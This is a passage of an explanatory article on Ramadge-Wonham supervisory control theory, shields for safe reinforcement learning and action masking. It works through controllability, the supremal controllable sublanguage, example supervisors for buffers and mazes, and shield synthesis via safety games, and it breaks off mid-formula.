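# Supervisory control of discrete-event systems and shields for reinforcement learning

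## What are supervisors, shields and action masks?

Supervisors, shields and action masks are components that limit what another system may do next. The supervisor, the oldest of the three, comes from control engineering. It tracks the steps a machine or process has taken and forbids some of the possible next steps, so that the process never breaks a given set of rules. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed the theory of supervisors in the 1980s with factories, road traffic, logistics and communication networks in mind. Shields and action masks belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A shield keeps the agent from taking unsafe actions, while an action mask removes some of the actions it can choose from in a given situation.

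### One coffee machine, three devices

*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) introduces supervisors with the example of a coffee machine. The machine can grind beans, brew, and pour the coffee, and a customer can press its button. Without restrictions, it might brew before grinding any beans, or grind more after brewing has started. The rules require all grinding to finish before brewing starts, and every cup to follow one of two recipes: one grind and two brews, or two grinds and three brews for stronger coffee.

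The supervisor enforces these rules only by disabling actions. When the customer has pressed the button, it disables brewing and pouring, which leaves grinding. After one grind both recipes are still possible, so the supervisor lets the machine do either a second grind or a first brew. It disables a third grind because no recipe includes one. Pouring stays disabled until one of the recipes is complete. The supervisor cannot disable the button press, because customers decide when to press it.

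Now suppose that a learning agent operates the machine and receives a reward whenever a customer likes the coffee. The agent has to try things out to learn, and some of what it tries would break the rules. A pre-shield is a shield that gives the agent a list of safe steps before each choice. A post-shield checks the step after the agent picks it, lets it through if it is safe, and replaces it with a safe one if it is not.

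A mask can be much cruder. A programmer might write one line of code that removes "brew" from the agent's available actions whenever the water tank is empty, without working out what any action leads to later. The word "mask" refers only to the list of removed actions, which can come from a shield, the rules of a game or a programmer's hunch.

### Events, strings and automata

A discrete-event system has separate states and moves between them only when an event occurs. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), give the example of a factory machine that is idle, working or down. The machine changes state when it starts a job (α), finishes the job (β), breaks down (λ) or is repaired (μ). The model includes the order of events but not the times at which they occur.

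A string is a finite sequence of events, such as αλμ: the machine started, broke down and came back from repair. A prefix is any beginning of a string, so αλ is a prefix of αλμ, and the empty string ε is a prefix of everything. A language is a set of strings. The machine's language contains αβα but not αα, since the machine cannot start a second job while it is still working on the first. The whole language fits on one line,

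$$L(G) = (\alpha\beta + \alpha\lambda\mu)^*(\varepsilon + \alpha + \alpha\lambda)$$

where the plus sign means "or" and the star means "any number of times, including none". The machine goes through some number of full cycles and then, perhaps, part of another. This language is prefix-closed, meaning that it contains every prefix of each of its strings. The behaviour of any real process has this property, because a process cannot produce a string without first producing its beginning.

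A finite automaton is a device that generates such a language. It has a finite set of states with one initial state, a set of events, and a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and an event. The function may be undefined for some combinations, such as a breakdown in the idle state, because the idle machine cannot break down. Some states may be marked, which means that a task counts as completed there. The factory machine's only marked state is "idle", so αβ is a completed task and α is an unfinished one. Finite automata cannot generate every language. For example, if a buffer has no size limit, ensuring that nobody takes out more parts than others have put in requires a counter with no upper bound.

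Control engineers use the term "plant" for the system they want to control, and they model it as an automaton that generates events. The plant's language is the set of event strings it can generate. The specification is a second language, the set of strings the designer allows. For the coffee machine, the plant's language includes strings with grinding and brewing in any order, and the specification contains only those that follow the two recipes.

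### States, actions and rewards

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP by a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings.

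- A state is the situation at one moment, here the drone's cell, such as 4A.
- An action is what the agent can choose there, such as "north".
- The transition probabilities say where the action leads. North from 4A takes the drone to 4B with probability *p*, but the wind may push it into the building at 5B, with probability 1 − *p*.
- A reward is a number that the agent receives after a step, for instance +1 when it delivers the parcel.
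- A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state ("in 4A, fly north"), or that gives each action a probability.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An MDP thus separates the agent's choice from its outcome, which is random. The basic model of supervisory control uses events instead of actions and has no probabilities. An event is controllable if the supervisor can forbid it and uncontrollable otherwise. Grinding is controllable, while the customer's press of the button, a breakdown in a factory and the loss of a packet in a network are uncontrollable.

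### The two feedback loops

In the supervisor's loop, the plant generates an event, and the supervisor adds it to the string of events so far and sends back the set of events that it allows next. The plant then generates one of these, by some mechanism that the model leaves out, and the round starts again. Formally, a supervisor is a function

$$S: E^* \to 2^E, \qquad E_{uc} \subseteq S(\sigma) \text{ for every string } \sigma$$

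which assigns to each string σ of events from the set *E* a set of allowed events. The condition on the right says that this set always includes the uncontrollable events $E_{uc}$. How much a supervisor can achieve under that condition is the central problem of the theory.

A supervisor can prevent events but cannot force them. In another example from their survey, Ramadge and Wonham put a cat and a mouse in a maze and let the supervisor open and close all of the doors but one. It has to keep the animals from being in the same room, but it cannot drive either of them through a door. Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can take options away but cannot make things happen. According to Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, the field chose the word "supervisor" to distinguish an agent that disables events from a "controller", which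 conventionally meant something that forces them.

In each time step, a learning agent receives the current state and chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. A pre-shield acts at the start of the step by giving the agent the list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield acts between the agent and the environment, passing on either the agent's action or a safe replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues call these two forms preemptive and post-posed. Engineers compute both kinds of shield in advance from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment, which is a simplified finite model that allows every behaviour the real environment can show.

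The loops do not match exactly. A supervisor interacts only with the plant, which produces all the events. A shield interacts with both an agent and an environment, and it can veto only the agent's actions. A post-shield also chooses the replacement action.

A mask acts at the same point in the agent's loop as a pre-shield. Many agents compute a score for each action and then convert the scores into probabilities, and the mask changes the scores before they are converted. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions whose scores are all 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. If the third action is invalid, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. Its probability drops to almost zero and the other three rise to about 0.33 each. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*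 says pre-shields are simple to add to common learning algorithms because these come in versions that accept a list of forbidden actions.

Programmers usually use masks to rule out invalid actions, which has little to do with safety. A complicated game has far more actions in total than are valid in any one position. Dota 2, an online battle game, has 1,837,080 by the count that Huang and Ontañón cite, and buying an item is invalid whenever the player is short of gold. Invalid actions could instead be given a negative reward, but then, as *A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling* (2021) points out, the agent has to learn which actions are valid while learning which are good. Huang and Ontañón tried both methods in a small strategy game on maps of four sizes. Agents with a mask reached an average return of 40 on every map. Agents with penalties got no higher than 1 on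 any of the three larger maps, whatever the size of the penalty.

The mask generally comes from outside the agent, so the agent never learns why an action is missing, a weakness that *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) raises. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) takes its mask from a Petri net, a discrete-event model that supervisory control theorists also use. Rules in the net disable some of its transitions, so here the two fields use nearly the same terms.

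### Safety and liveness

The usefulness of these devices depends on the kind of rule. A safety property says that something bad never happens. As Alshiekh and colleagues define it, any run of the system that breaks the property has a finite beginning that already breaks it, and no continuation can undo the violation. "The water level never falls below one litre" is a safety property that can be checked state by state. "Whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" is also a safety property, but checking it takes some memory of the past.

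A liveness property says that something must eventually happen. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a request that is eventually followed by a grant. No finite record can show a violation, because the grant may still come later. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* classifies "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, because the deadline lets one tell after 30 minutes if the drone has failed.

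Shields typically enforce safety properties, because a component that can only forbid actions can prevent bad events but not make good ones happen. Supervisory control theory does have a requirement about finishing tasks, called nonblocking: from every state the plant can reach under supervision, it must still be able to reach some marked state. For the coffee machine, this means a finished cup always remains possible. Nonblocking is weaker than liveness because it doesn't require the machine ever to pour.

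### Where the devices come from

Ramadge and Wonham presented a first version of the theory of supervisors in 1982. Wonham and colleagues recall reactions that ranged from indifference to hostility, including an anonymous reviewer who wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The full account, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, appeared in 1987, after a third journal accepted it. Shields came almost three decades later from a different field, the formal verification of hardware. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues wanted to guarantee a few critical properties of designs too complex to verify as a whole, such as a traffic-light controller that must never show green to both roads. Their shield reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it has to. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid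 Systems* (2023) credits them with the term "shielding". Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem and Bettina Könighofer, adapted the idea to learning agents in 2017. Masks have no comparable founding paper. They developed as a programming detail in game-playing agents, and Huang and Ontañón complain that papers usually gave them only a few sentences. The AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), has one sentence on masking, which explains that the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The same technique was later used in agents that schedule factory work.

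Engineers who study human operators use "supervisory control" in a different sense, to describe a person overseeing automated equipment, giving it occasional instructions and stepping in when something goes wrong. The phrase is also the "SC" in SCADA, the systems through which operators monitor pipelines and waterworks. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor is a mathematical function, not a person. An automaton can carry it out, and it outputs a new set of allowed events after every event.

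A supervisor and a pre-shield both use what has happened so far to determine which next steps are permitted, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists supervisory control among the techniques for deriving a shield. Are they the same idea, and if so, does that hold for post-shields and masks as well? The answer matters because the older theory of supervisory control includes exact results about specifications that no supervisor can enforce, and these results would also apply to any shield that is a supervisor. The second question is therefore which specifications cannot be enforced according to that theory.

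## How does supervisory control theory decide what to forbid?

A supervisor cannot enforce a specification if an uncontrollable event can violate it after a sequence of events that the specification allows. For example, suppose the factory machine, which can be idle, working or down, must never break down. Starting a job does not violate this rule, but a working machine can break down, and the supervisor cannot disable breakdowns. It therefore cannot enforce the rule as written. It can enforce the stricter rule that the machine never starts, which in this case is the least restrictive rule it can enforce that prevents breakdowns.

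Supervisory control theory turns this reasoning into a test of whether a supervisor can enforce a given specification exactly. If it can't, a procedure finds the largest part of the specification that a supervisor can enforce, and that part determines which events to forbid.

### The plant under supervision

The designer supplies the plant's automaton, a division of its events into controllable and uncontrollable ones, and a specification. Ehlers and colleagues write the automaton as

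$$G = (X, x_0, X_m, E, \delta), \qquad E = E_c \cup E_{uc}$$

with states $X$, initial state $x_0$, marked states $X_m$, transition function $\delta$, controllable events $E_c$ and uncontrollable events $E_{uc}$. $L(G)$ is again the plant's language.

Whether an event is controllable depends on the equipment. The coffee machine's control logic can leave the actuators for grinding, brewing and pouring switched off, but the machine has no actuator that can stop the customer from pressing a button.

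A supervisor $S$ allows the events $S(\sigma)$ after each string σ. Under this supervisor, the plant generates a language $L(S/G)$ that may be smaller than $L(G)$. This language contains the empty string, and it contains a longer string σ*e* exactly when it contains σ, the supervisor allows *e* after σ, and the plant can generate σ*e*.

The simplest supervisor forbids every controllable event all the time. Ehlers and colleagues call this the most restrictive supervisor and point out that it can be used to test whether any supervisor can keep the plant within the rules. Every other supervisor permits at least as much, so if the plant can break the rules under the most restrictive one, it can break them under all the others too. The most restrictive supervisor is impractical, however, because no machine in a factory could start under it. The useful supervisor is the maximally permissive one,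 which forbids an event only where allowing it would make the requirements unenforceable, and most of the theory is about finding it.

### The controllability condition

Let *K* be the specification and $\overline{K}$ the set of all prefixes of its strings. Ramadge and Wonham call *K* controllable if

$$\overline{K}E_{uc} \cap L(G) \subseteq \overline{K}$$

The left side contains every string that the plant can generate and that consists of a beginning of an allowed string followed by one uncontrollable event. The condition is that each of these strings is also the beginning of an allowed string. Uncontrollable events that the plant cannot generate at that point don't matter. For example, an idle machine cannot break down, so a specification may leave out breakdowns of idle machines without becoming uncontrollable.

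The condition is easy to violate by accident. A customer can press the coffee machine's button while it is brewing, and the machine ignores the press. Ehlers and colleagues include these presses in their specification as events that leave the specification's state unchanged. Without them, a press during brewing would produce a string that the plant can generate but the specification lacks, so the specification would be uncontrollable even with the same recipes. The recipes themselves would be unenforceable if grinding were uncontrollable, because the supervisor could not prevent a third grind.

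The central theorem is that, for a nonempty language *K* containing only strings the plant can generate, a supervisor with $L(S/G) = K$ exists if and only if *K* is prefix-closed and controllable. *K* must be prefix-closed because the behaviour of any real process is prefix-closed.

Controllability is necessary because a supervisor has to allow every uncontrollable event. Suppose some supervisor *S* achieves exactly *K*, and let σ be a string in *K*. If the plant can generate σ*u* for some uncontrollable event *u*, then it can generate σ*u* under supervision, since $S(\sigma)$ contains *u*. So σ*u* belongs to $L(S/G)$, which is *K*.

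For the other direction, assume that *K* is prefix-closed and controllable. The following supervisor achieves it:

$$S(\sigma) = E_{uc} \cup \{e \in E_c : \sigma e \in K\}$$

After each string σ in *K*, the supervisor allows all uncontrollable events, plus the controllable events that keep the string in *K*. Induction on string length shows that the supervised plant generates exactly *K*. Both languages contain the empty string. Suppose they agree on all strings up to some length, and that an event *e* extends a shared string σ.

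- If *e* is controllable, the supervisor allows it exactly when σ*e* is in *K*, and the plant can generate every string in *K*.
- If *e* is uncontrollable, the supervisor always allows it, so σ*e* can occur whenever the plant can generate it. Controllability guarantees that every such string is in *K*.

The languages therefore also agree on strings that are one event longer, and by repetition on strings of any length.

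This supervisor looks only one event ahead, which is enough because a controllable *K* contains no string after which uncontrollable events can break the specification. For an uncontrollable *K*, the same formula fails because it lets the plant reach a point where the specification can be broken by an uncontrollable event, which the supervisor can't forbid.

The theorem also covers plants that are not finite automata, such as those with unlimited buffers or counters, although computing a supervisor for them is a separate problem. If the supervisor must also keep the completion of tasks possible (nonblocking), *K* has to satisfy a further condition on marked states. The theory takes *K* as given, and Ramadge and Wonham acknowledge that they do not address how a designer should arrive at a specification.

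### The largest enforceable part

When a specification fails the test, the designer has to give up some of its strings. In their original 1987 paper, Ramadge and Wonham reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable language inside the legal one. It isn't obvious that there is a largest one, because a specification might have two controllable parts but no controllable part that contains both. The designer would then have to choose between them.

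This can't happen, because the union of two controllable languages is always controllable. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be controllable, and let σ be a prefix of some string in their union. That string belongs to one of the two languages, say $K_1$. Suppose the plant can generate σ*u* for an uncontrollable event *u*. Since $K_1$ is controllable, σ*u* is a prefix of a string in $K_1$ and therefore of a string in the union, as controllability requires. The same argument works for any number of languages, including infinitely many.

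The union of all controllable languages contained in *K* is therefore the largest controllable language contained in *K*. It is called the supremal controllable sublanguage, $K^{\uparrow}$. If *K* is prefix-closed, so is $K^{\uparrow}$, because adding the missing prefixes to a controllable sublanguage of *K* keeps it controllable and inside *K*. By the theorem, if $K^{\uparrow}$ is also nonempty, some supervisor achieves it exactly. That supervisor is maximally permissive, because any supervisor that keeps the plant inside *K* produces a controllable sublanguage of *K*, which $K^{\uparrow}$ contains.

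The empty language counts as controllable, so $K^{\uparrow}$ always exists but may be empty. If it is empty, uncontrollable events can violate the specification from the start, and no supervisor can enforce any part of it.

The union must be of languages, not of the supervisors' permissions. Suppose a plant can generate $c_1$ and then $c_2$, both controllable, and the rule is that $c_2$ must never occur. A supervisor that forbids only $c_1$ satisfies the rule, because $c_2$ can occur only after $c_1$. So does a supervisor that forbids only $c_2$. But a supervisor that allows every event that either of these allows forbids nothing, so the plant can generate $c_1$ and then $c_2$, which breaks the rule.

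According to Wonham and colleagues, the idea of a unique largest solution came from an older theory of regulators for linear systems, in which engineers look for the largest subspace with a certain property. Supervisory control uses languages instead of subspaces. Ramadge and Wonham warn that such an optimum is far from guaranteed. It does not exist in versions of the theory with communication delays or simultaneous events, and it may not exist when the supervisor doesn't see all the events. Where it does exist, the designer need not search through competing solutions.

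A designer may want to keep the plant within *K* while still allowing some minimum set of behaviours $K_{min}$. A suitable supervisor exists exactly when $K_{min}$ is contained in the supremal controllable sublanguage $K^{\uparrow}$, which is the most that any supervisor can permit while enforcing *K*. Otherwise, the designer has to change the specification or the equipment.

### Computing it by removing states

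The definition of $K^{\uparrow}$ as a union of possibly infinitely many languages gives no method for finding it. Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, supplied one by describing it as the largest fixed point of an operator Ω, that is, the largest language that Ω leaves unchanged. In the notation used here, the operator is

$$\Omega(J) = K \cap \sup\{T : T = \overline{T},\; TE_{uc} \cap L(G) \subseteq \overline{J}\}$$

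where "sup" stands for the largest such language *T*. Given a candidate language *J*, the operator keeps a string of *K* only if no uncontrollable event, at any point along the string, can take the plant outside the prefixes of *J*. One starts with $K_0 = K$ and computes $K_1 = \Omega(K_0)$, $K_2 = \Omega(K_1)$ and so on. Each round can only remove strings. When finite automata represent the plant and the specification, the sequence stops changing after finitely many rounds, and the language it stops at is $K^{\uparrow}$.

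On finite automata with a prefix-closed specification, the computation comes down to removing states:

1. Run the plant and the specification side by side. A combined state is a pair of a plant state and a specification state.
2. Remove every combined state in which the plant can generate an uncontrollable event that the specification does not allow.
3. Remove every remaining state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. Repeat this until a round removes nothing.
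4. If the initial state is gone, no supervisor exists. Otherwise, the supervisor keeps track of the combined state. It forbids each controllable event that the specification does not allow there or that leads to a removed state.

Every removal is necessary because one or more uncontrollable events can lead from a removed state to a violation that the supervisor cannot stop. Any supervisor that enforces the specification must therefore keep the plant out of that state. The removals are also sufficient, because uncontrollable events lead from the remaining states only to remaining states, which makes the remaining language controllable. If the supervisor must also be nonblocking, each round also removes states from which the plant can no longer reach a marked state.

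The supervisor thus forbids the last controllable event before a violation becomes unavoidable, which may be several events before the violation occurs. Ramadge and Wonham's maze, which holds a cat and a mouse, is a small example. The maze has five rooms, so the two animals have 25 combined positions. The rules exclude the five in which they share a room. The supervisor can close every door except a cat door between rooms 1 and 3. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse in room 3, no rule has been broken yet, but the supervisor can't stop the cat from going through that door. The algorithm therefore also removes this position and the one with the rooms swapped.

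The maze's second requirement is that both animals can always return to their starting rooms. The resulting supervisor lets either animal leave while both are at home. Once the cat has left, the supervisor keeps the mouse shut in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. Once the mouse has left, the supervisor keeps the cat shut in and lets the mouse enter only rooms from which it can return. An automaton with two states can implement this supervisor.

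### Two machines and a one-place buffer

A small production line is enough to show the whole computation. Machine 1 makes parts and puts them into a buffer with room for one. Machine 2 takes parts out of the buffer and processes them. There are four events:

- $a_1$: machine 1 starts (controllable)
- $b_1$: machine 1 finishes and puts its part into the buffer (uncontrollable)
- $a_2$: machine 2 starts by taking the part from the buffer (controllable)
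- $b_2$: machine 2 finishes (uncontrollable)

Each machine is either idle or working, so the plant has four states. The plant doesn't include the buffer, so in it machine 1 can finish ten parts in a row and machine 2 can start without a part. The specification adds the buffer as an automaton with two states, empty and full. The event $b_1$ takes it from empty to full, and $a_2$ takes it from full to empty. The specification forbids $b_1$ when the buffer is full, because the buffer would overflow, and $a_2$ when it is empty. The events $a_1$ and $b_2$ don't affect the buffer, so the specification allows them in both states.

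This specification is not controllable. It allows the string $a_1b_1a_1$, in which machine 1 makes a part, puts it into the buffer and starts on another. Machine 1 will finish the second part at some point, so the plant can generate $a_1b_1a_1b_1$. The specification does not contain this string, but the supervisor cannot forbid the final $b_1$ because $b_1$ is uncontrollable. The other rule causes no such difficulty, because machine 2 can break it only by starting, which the supervisor can forbid.

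The plant has four states and the buffer has two, which gives eight combined states. The line can reach all eight from its initial state, in which both machines are idle and the buffer is empty.

| Machine 1 | Buffer | Machine 2 | Legal next events | Result | Supervisor forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | empty | idle | $a_1$ | keep | $a_2$ |
| working | empty | idle | $b_1$ | keep | $a_2$ |
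| idle | full | idle | $a_1$, $a_2$ | keep | $a_1$ |
| working | full | idle | $a_2$ | remove: $b_1$ can cause overflow | – |
| idle | empty | working | $a_1$, $b_2$ | keep | nothing |
| working | empty | working | $b_1$, $b_2$ | keep | nothing |
| idle | full | working | $a_1$, $b_2$ | keep | $a_1$ |
| working | full | working | $b_2$ | remove: $b_1$ can cause overflow | – |

The first round removes the two states in which machine 1 is working while the buffer is full. The second round checks for uncontrollable events that lead from a remaining state into one of these two. There are none, because the only way in from a remaining state is for machine 1 to start while the buffer is full, and the start event $a_1$ is controllable. The algorithm stops with six states.

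We can now read the supervisor off the table. It forbids $a_1$ when the buffer is full and $a_2$ when the buffer is empty. (Machine 2 can't start while it is already working, so it doesn't matter whether the supervisor forbids $a_2$ then.) Although the computation went through eight states, the supervisor only needs to remember whether the buffer is full.

The prohibition on $a_2$ is copied from the specification, but the one on $a_1$ does not appear there. The specification requires only that machine 1 not finish when the buffer is full. The supervisor cannot prevent machine 1 from finishing, so it has to prevent the machine from starting.

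This also rules out some legal behaviour. In the string $a_1b_1a_1a_2b_1$, machine 1 starts its second part while the first is still in the buffer, machine 2 collects the first part in time, and nothing overflows. The supervisor still forbids this string because it cannot force machine 2 to collect the part or delay machine 1 once it has started, so whether the buffer overflowed would depend on which machine acted first. Machine 1 therefore sometimes stands idle when it could have been working safely. By the union argument, no other supervisor can avoid this without risking an overflow.

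The states that the algorithm removes depend heavily on how events are divided into controllable and uncontrollable. Suppose that machine 1 starts by itself whenever it is idle, so that $a_1$ is uncontrollable too. The first round removes the same two states as before. The second round removes the two states with machine 1 idle and the buffer full, because $a_1$ leads from them to removed states. The third round removes the two states with machine 1 working and the buffer empty, because $b_1$ leads from them to states removed in the second round. The fourth round removes the remaining states, including the initial state, so no supervisor exists. Machine 1 can keep producing parts, and a supervisor cannot force machine 2 to take them.

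Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, apply the controllability theorem to an MDP in which some actions are uncontrollable. Their example also has a one-place buffer, between two robots that move around a grid. The first robot may deliver an item only if the buffer is empty, the second may pick one up only if it is full, and each must deliver within five steps of picking up. Suppose the first robot picks up an item while the buffer is still full, expecting the second to empty it in the next step. If the second robot then breaks down, the buffer stays full and the five steps may run out before anyone repairs it. Raman and colleagues conclude that the first robot must not pick up an item unless the buffer is empty, almost the same prohibition as the one on $a_1$. They reason informally and omit the formal computation.

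### What the computation costs

If the plant has *m* states and the specification has *n*, there are at most *mn* combined states. Each round of the algorithm except the last removes at least one of them. Ramadge and Wonham give *mn* as the maximum number of rounds and show that the total computation time grows at most in proportion to $m^2n^2$. Testing whether a specification is controllable takes less time because it needs only one pass over the combined states. Both times are polynomial, which computer scientists usually consider manageable.

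However, *m* itself grows very quickly. Engineers describe a factory machine by machine, and every combination of the machines' states is a state of the whole plant, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which have $5^{10}$ combined states, or about ten million. The production line from the example grows in the same way if one adds more machines, with a one-place buffer between each pair of neighbours. It has 8 combined states with two machines, 32 with three, 524,288 with ten, and about 550 billion with twenty. Wonham and colleagues report that early attempts to use the theory in industry ran into this problem, known as state explosion.

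A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem in general. Gohari and Wonham (2000), in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, showed that a polynomial-time method probably does not exist when the plant consists of many components running side by side, or when many separate specifications have to hold together. Rohloff and Lafortune (2005), in *PSPACE-completeness of modular supervisory control problems*, showed that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a supervisor exists that makes a system of several modules achieve a global specification. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

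These results are about the general case, but some useful special cases are easy. Ramadge and Wonham discuss mutual exclusion, where at most *k* of the machines may be in certain states at once, for instance because they share *k* tools. If the machines are otherwise independent, a polynomial-time method finds a maximally permissive supervisor whenever the problem has a solution, because it can analyse the machines one by one instead of in combination. However, if the machines have even one event in common, that rules out a polynomial-time method.

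Another way to reduce the computation is to write several small supervisors instead of one large one. Ramadge and Wonham compare the two approaches on a factory in which two machines feed a buffer and a third takes parts from it. All three can break down, and there are rules about the order of repairs. A single supervisor computed for all the rules has 96 states and 302 transitions, too large for them to print. They then build a small supervisor for each rule by hand. The one that prevents overflow counts the empty places in the buffer, subtracts the number of feeding machines at work, and forbids either feeding machine to start when the result is zero. This extends the prohibition on $a_1$ to a larger buffer, since each machine in effect reserves a place for its part when it starts. Together, the small supervisors permit exactly what the 96-state supervisor permits. In other cases, supervisors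 designed separately can block one another.

The size of a supervisor is a separate matter from the amount of computation needed to find it. We can see from the table that the line with two machines needs only two states of memory, but finding the smallest possible supervisor is hard in general. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, showed that the basic problem is easy to solve by dynamic programming when the supervisor sees every event, but becomes intractable if the supervisor must have as few states as possible. Ramadge and Wonham think a clearly structured supervisor is probably worth more in practice than a minimal one.

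Later researchers also replaced explicit lists of states and transitions with binary decision diagrams, which represent a large set of states by a compact rule for deciding whether a given state belongs to it. Wonham and colleagues compare this to writing the number 123 in decimal notation instead of as a row of 123 strokes. The diagrams often help a great deal, but the worst case remains exponential.

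*Nonblocking Modular Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to avoid building the combined automaton. The usual algorithm first computes a small supervisor for each rule. A learning program then runs many random simulations of the whole system to find out which events tend to leave it stuck. For each state, it estimates a value for every controllable event, and a clustering method uses these values to sort the events into those the supervisor allows and those it forbids. Earlier supervisors of this type allowed too little because a learning agent normally picks a single action in each state, whereas a supervisor may allow any number of events. With clustering, the number of states the system could reach without getting stuck rose from 56 to 72 for an industrial transfer line and from 481 to 3,558 for a group of automated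 vehicles. Unlike the exhaustive computation, this method does not guarantee maximal permissiveness, because simulation can only sample the possible strings.

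## How is a shield for a learning agent computed?

To compute a shield, engineers describe the rules and the environment as finite automata and combine them into a game against the environment. The shield then permits only actions after which the game can still be won. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted this method from Bloem and colleagues' 2015 hardware shield.

### Correcting a circuit

The 2015 example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller receives a signal when an emergency vehicle approaches, and in each time step it outputs a colour for each road. A real controller might also respond to other traffic lights, pedestrian buttons and the weather, so it may be infeasible to prove that it never makes a mistake. The shield only has to enforce three rules:

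1. The two roads never have green at the same time.
2. When an emergency vehicle is approaching, both roads have red.
3. Green never passes directly from one road to the other. Both roads have red in between.

A shield that always showed red to both roads would satisfy these rules but stop all traffic. Bloem and colleagues therefore require both correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means the controller and the shield together always satisfy the rules. Minimum interference means the shield changes an output only when it has to, and as little as possible. They require this because the controller probably has other useful properties that nobody wrote down.

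The first two rules need no memory, and a shield for them takes three logic gates. For the third rule, the shield has to store which road had green last. It also has to correct a wrong output in the same time step, because it cannot halt the controller or wait for later steps.

This makes it hard to judge, after each correction, whether the controller's next output is another mistake. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield could change this to green for the farm road only, or to red for both. Green for the highway in the next step would be correct if the controller was supposed to output red for both, but a mistake if it was supposed to keep the farm road green. Bloem and colleagues therefore have the shield continue from both possibilities and count a second violation only if the next output fits neither.

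They also limit how long a correction may last. A shield is *k*-stabilising if, once a violation by the controller becomes unavoidable, it deviates from the controller's outputs for at most *k* consecutive steps. If the controller makes a second mistake within those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to keep its changes small.

Bloem and colleagues tested a shield with *k* = 1 on a controller in which they had planted two bugs. In step 7 of the test, the controller switched green directly from the farm road to the highway, and the shield changed the output to red for both roads. In step 8, the controller again gave green to the highway, which was now legal, and the shield let it through. In step 12, an emergency vehicle approached and the controller left the farm road on green, which the shield changed to red.

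For some specifications, no *k* is large enough. Suppose a circuit with two outputs must either keep the first on and the second off forever, or keep the first off forever. If it starts with both on, the shield has to choose one of these patterns. The circuit may then follow the other forever, and the shield has to overrule it at every step because of one initial mistake.

A shield sometimes has to act before the circuit has broken any rule. Bloem and colleagues find the right moment with a safety game, in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the play never visits an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. Once an output takes the play out of this region, the environment can force a violation whatever the system outputs later, so the shield must correct that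 output immediately.

The computation took a fraction of a second for the traffic lights, but its worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of states in the specification, because the shield may have to keep track of any set of possible states. The time also depends on the number of outputs. For a circuit that shares a data bus between several devices, two sets of rules each gave an automaton with 12 states. Computing the shield took 0.1 seconds for the set with three outputs but had not finished after an hour for the set with seven.

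### From the rules to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot-water tank to explain their version. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Each second, an agent chooses whether the valve is open or closed. The agent tries to save energy but doesn't know in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

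The shield for this agent takes five steps to build:

1. Write the specification as a safety automaton. The automaton reads an observation and an action in every time step, and it enters an error state as soon as they break a rule. For the tank, it has to count how long the valve has had its current setting.
2. Write the abstraction, a second automaton that describes how the environment may respond to each action. It may also allow behaviour that the real MDP never shows. The tank's level can rise by 0 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and fall by 0 to 1 while it is closed. The heater doesn't appear, because it has no effect on safety.
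3. Run the two automata side by side as a safety game. In each round the environment chooses an observation, and the system then chooses an action.
4. Compute the winning region *W*.
5. Let the shield allow an action exactly when it leads to a state in *W*.

For the first step, designers can write the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, and translate them into an automaton with known methods. The rule for opening the valve is

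$$G\big((\mathit{close} \wedge X\,\mathit{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\mathit{open} \wedge XXX\,\mathit{open})\big)$$

where *G* means "always" and *X* means "in the next second". Whenever the valve is closed now and open a second later, it must also be open in the two seconds after that.

The third step needs a decision about environments that don't behave as the abstraction describes. If *F* and $F_M$ are the safe states of the specification automaton and the abstraction, and *Q* and $Q_M$ are all their states, the safe states of the game are

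$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \cup (Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M))$$

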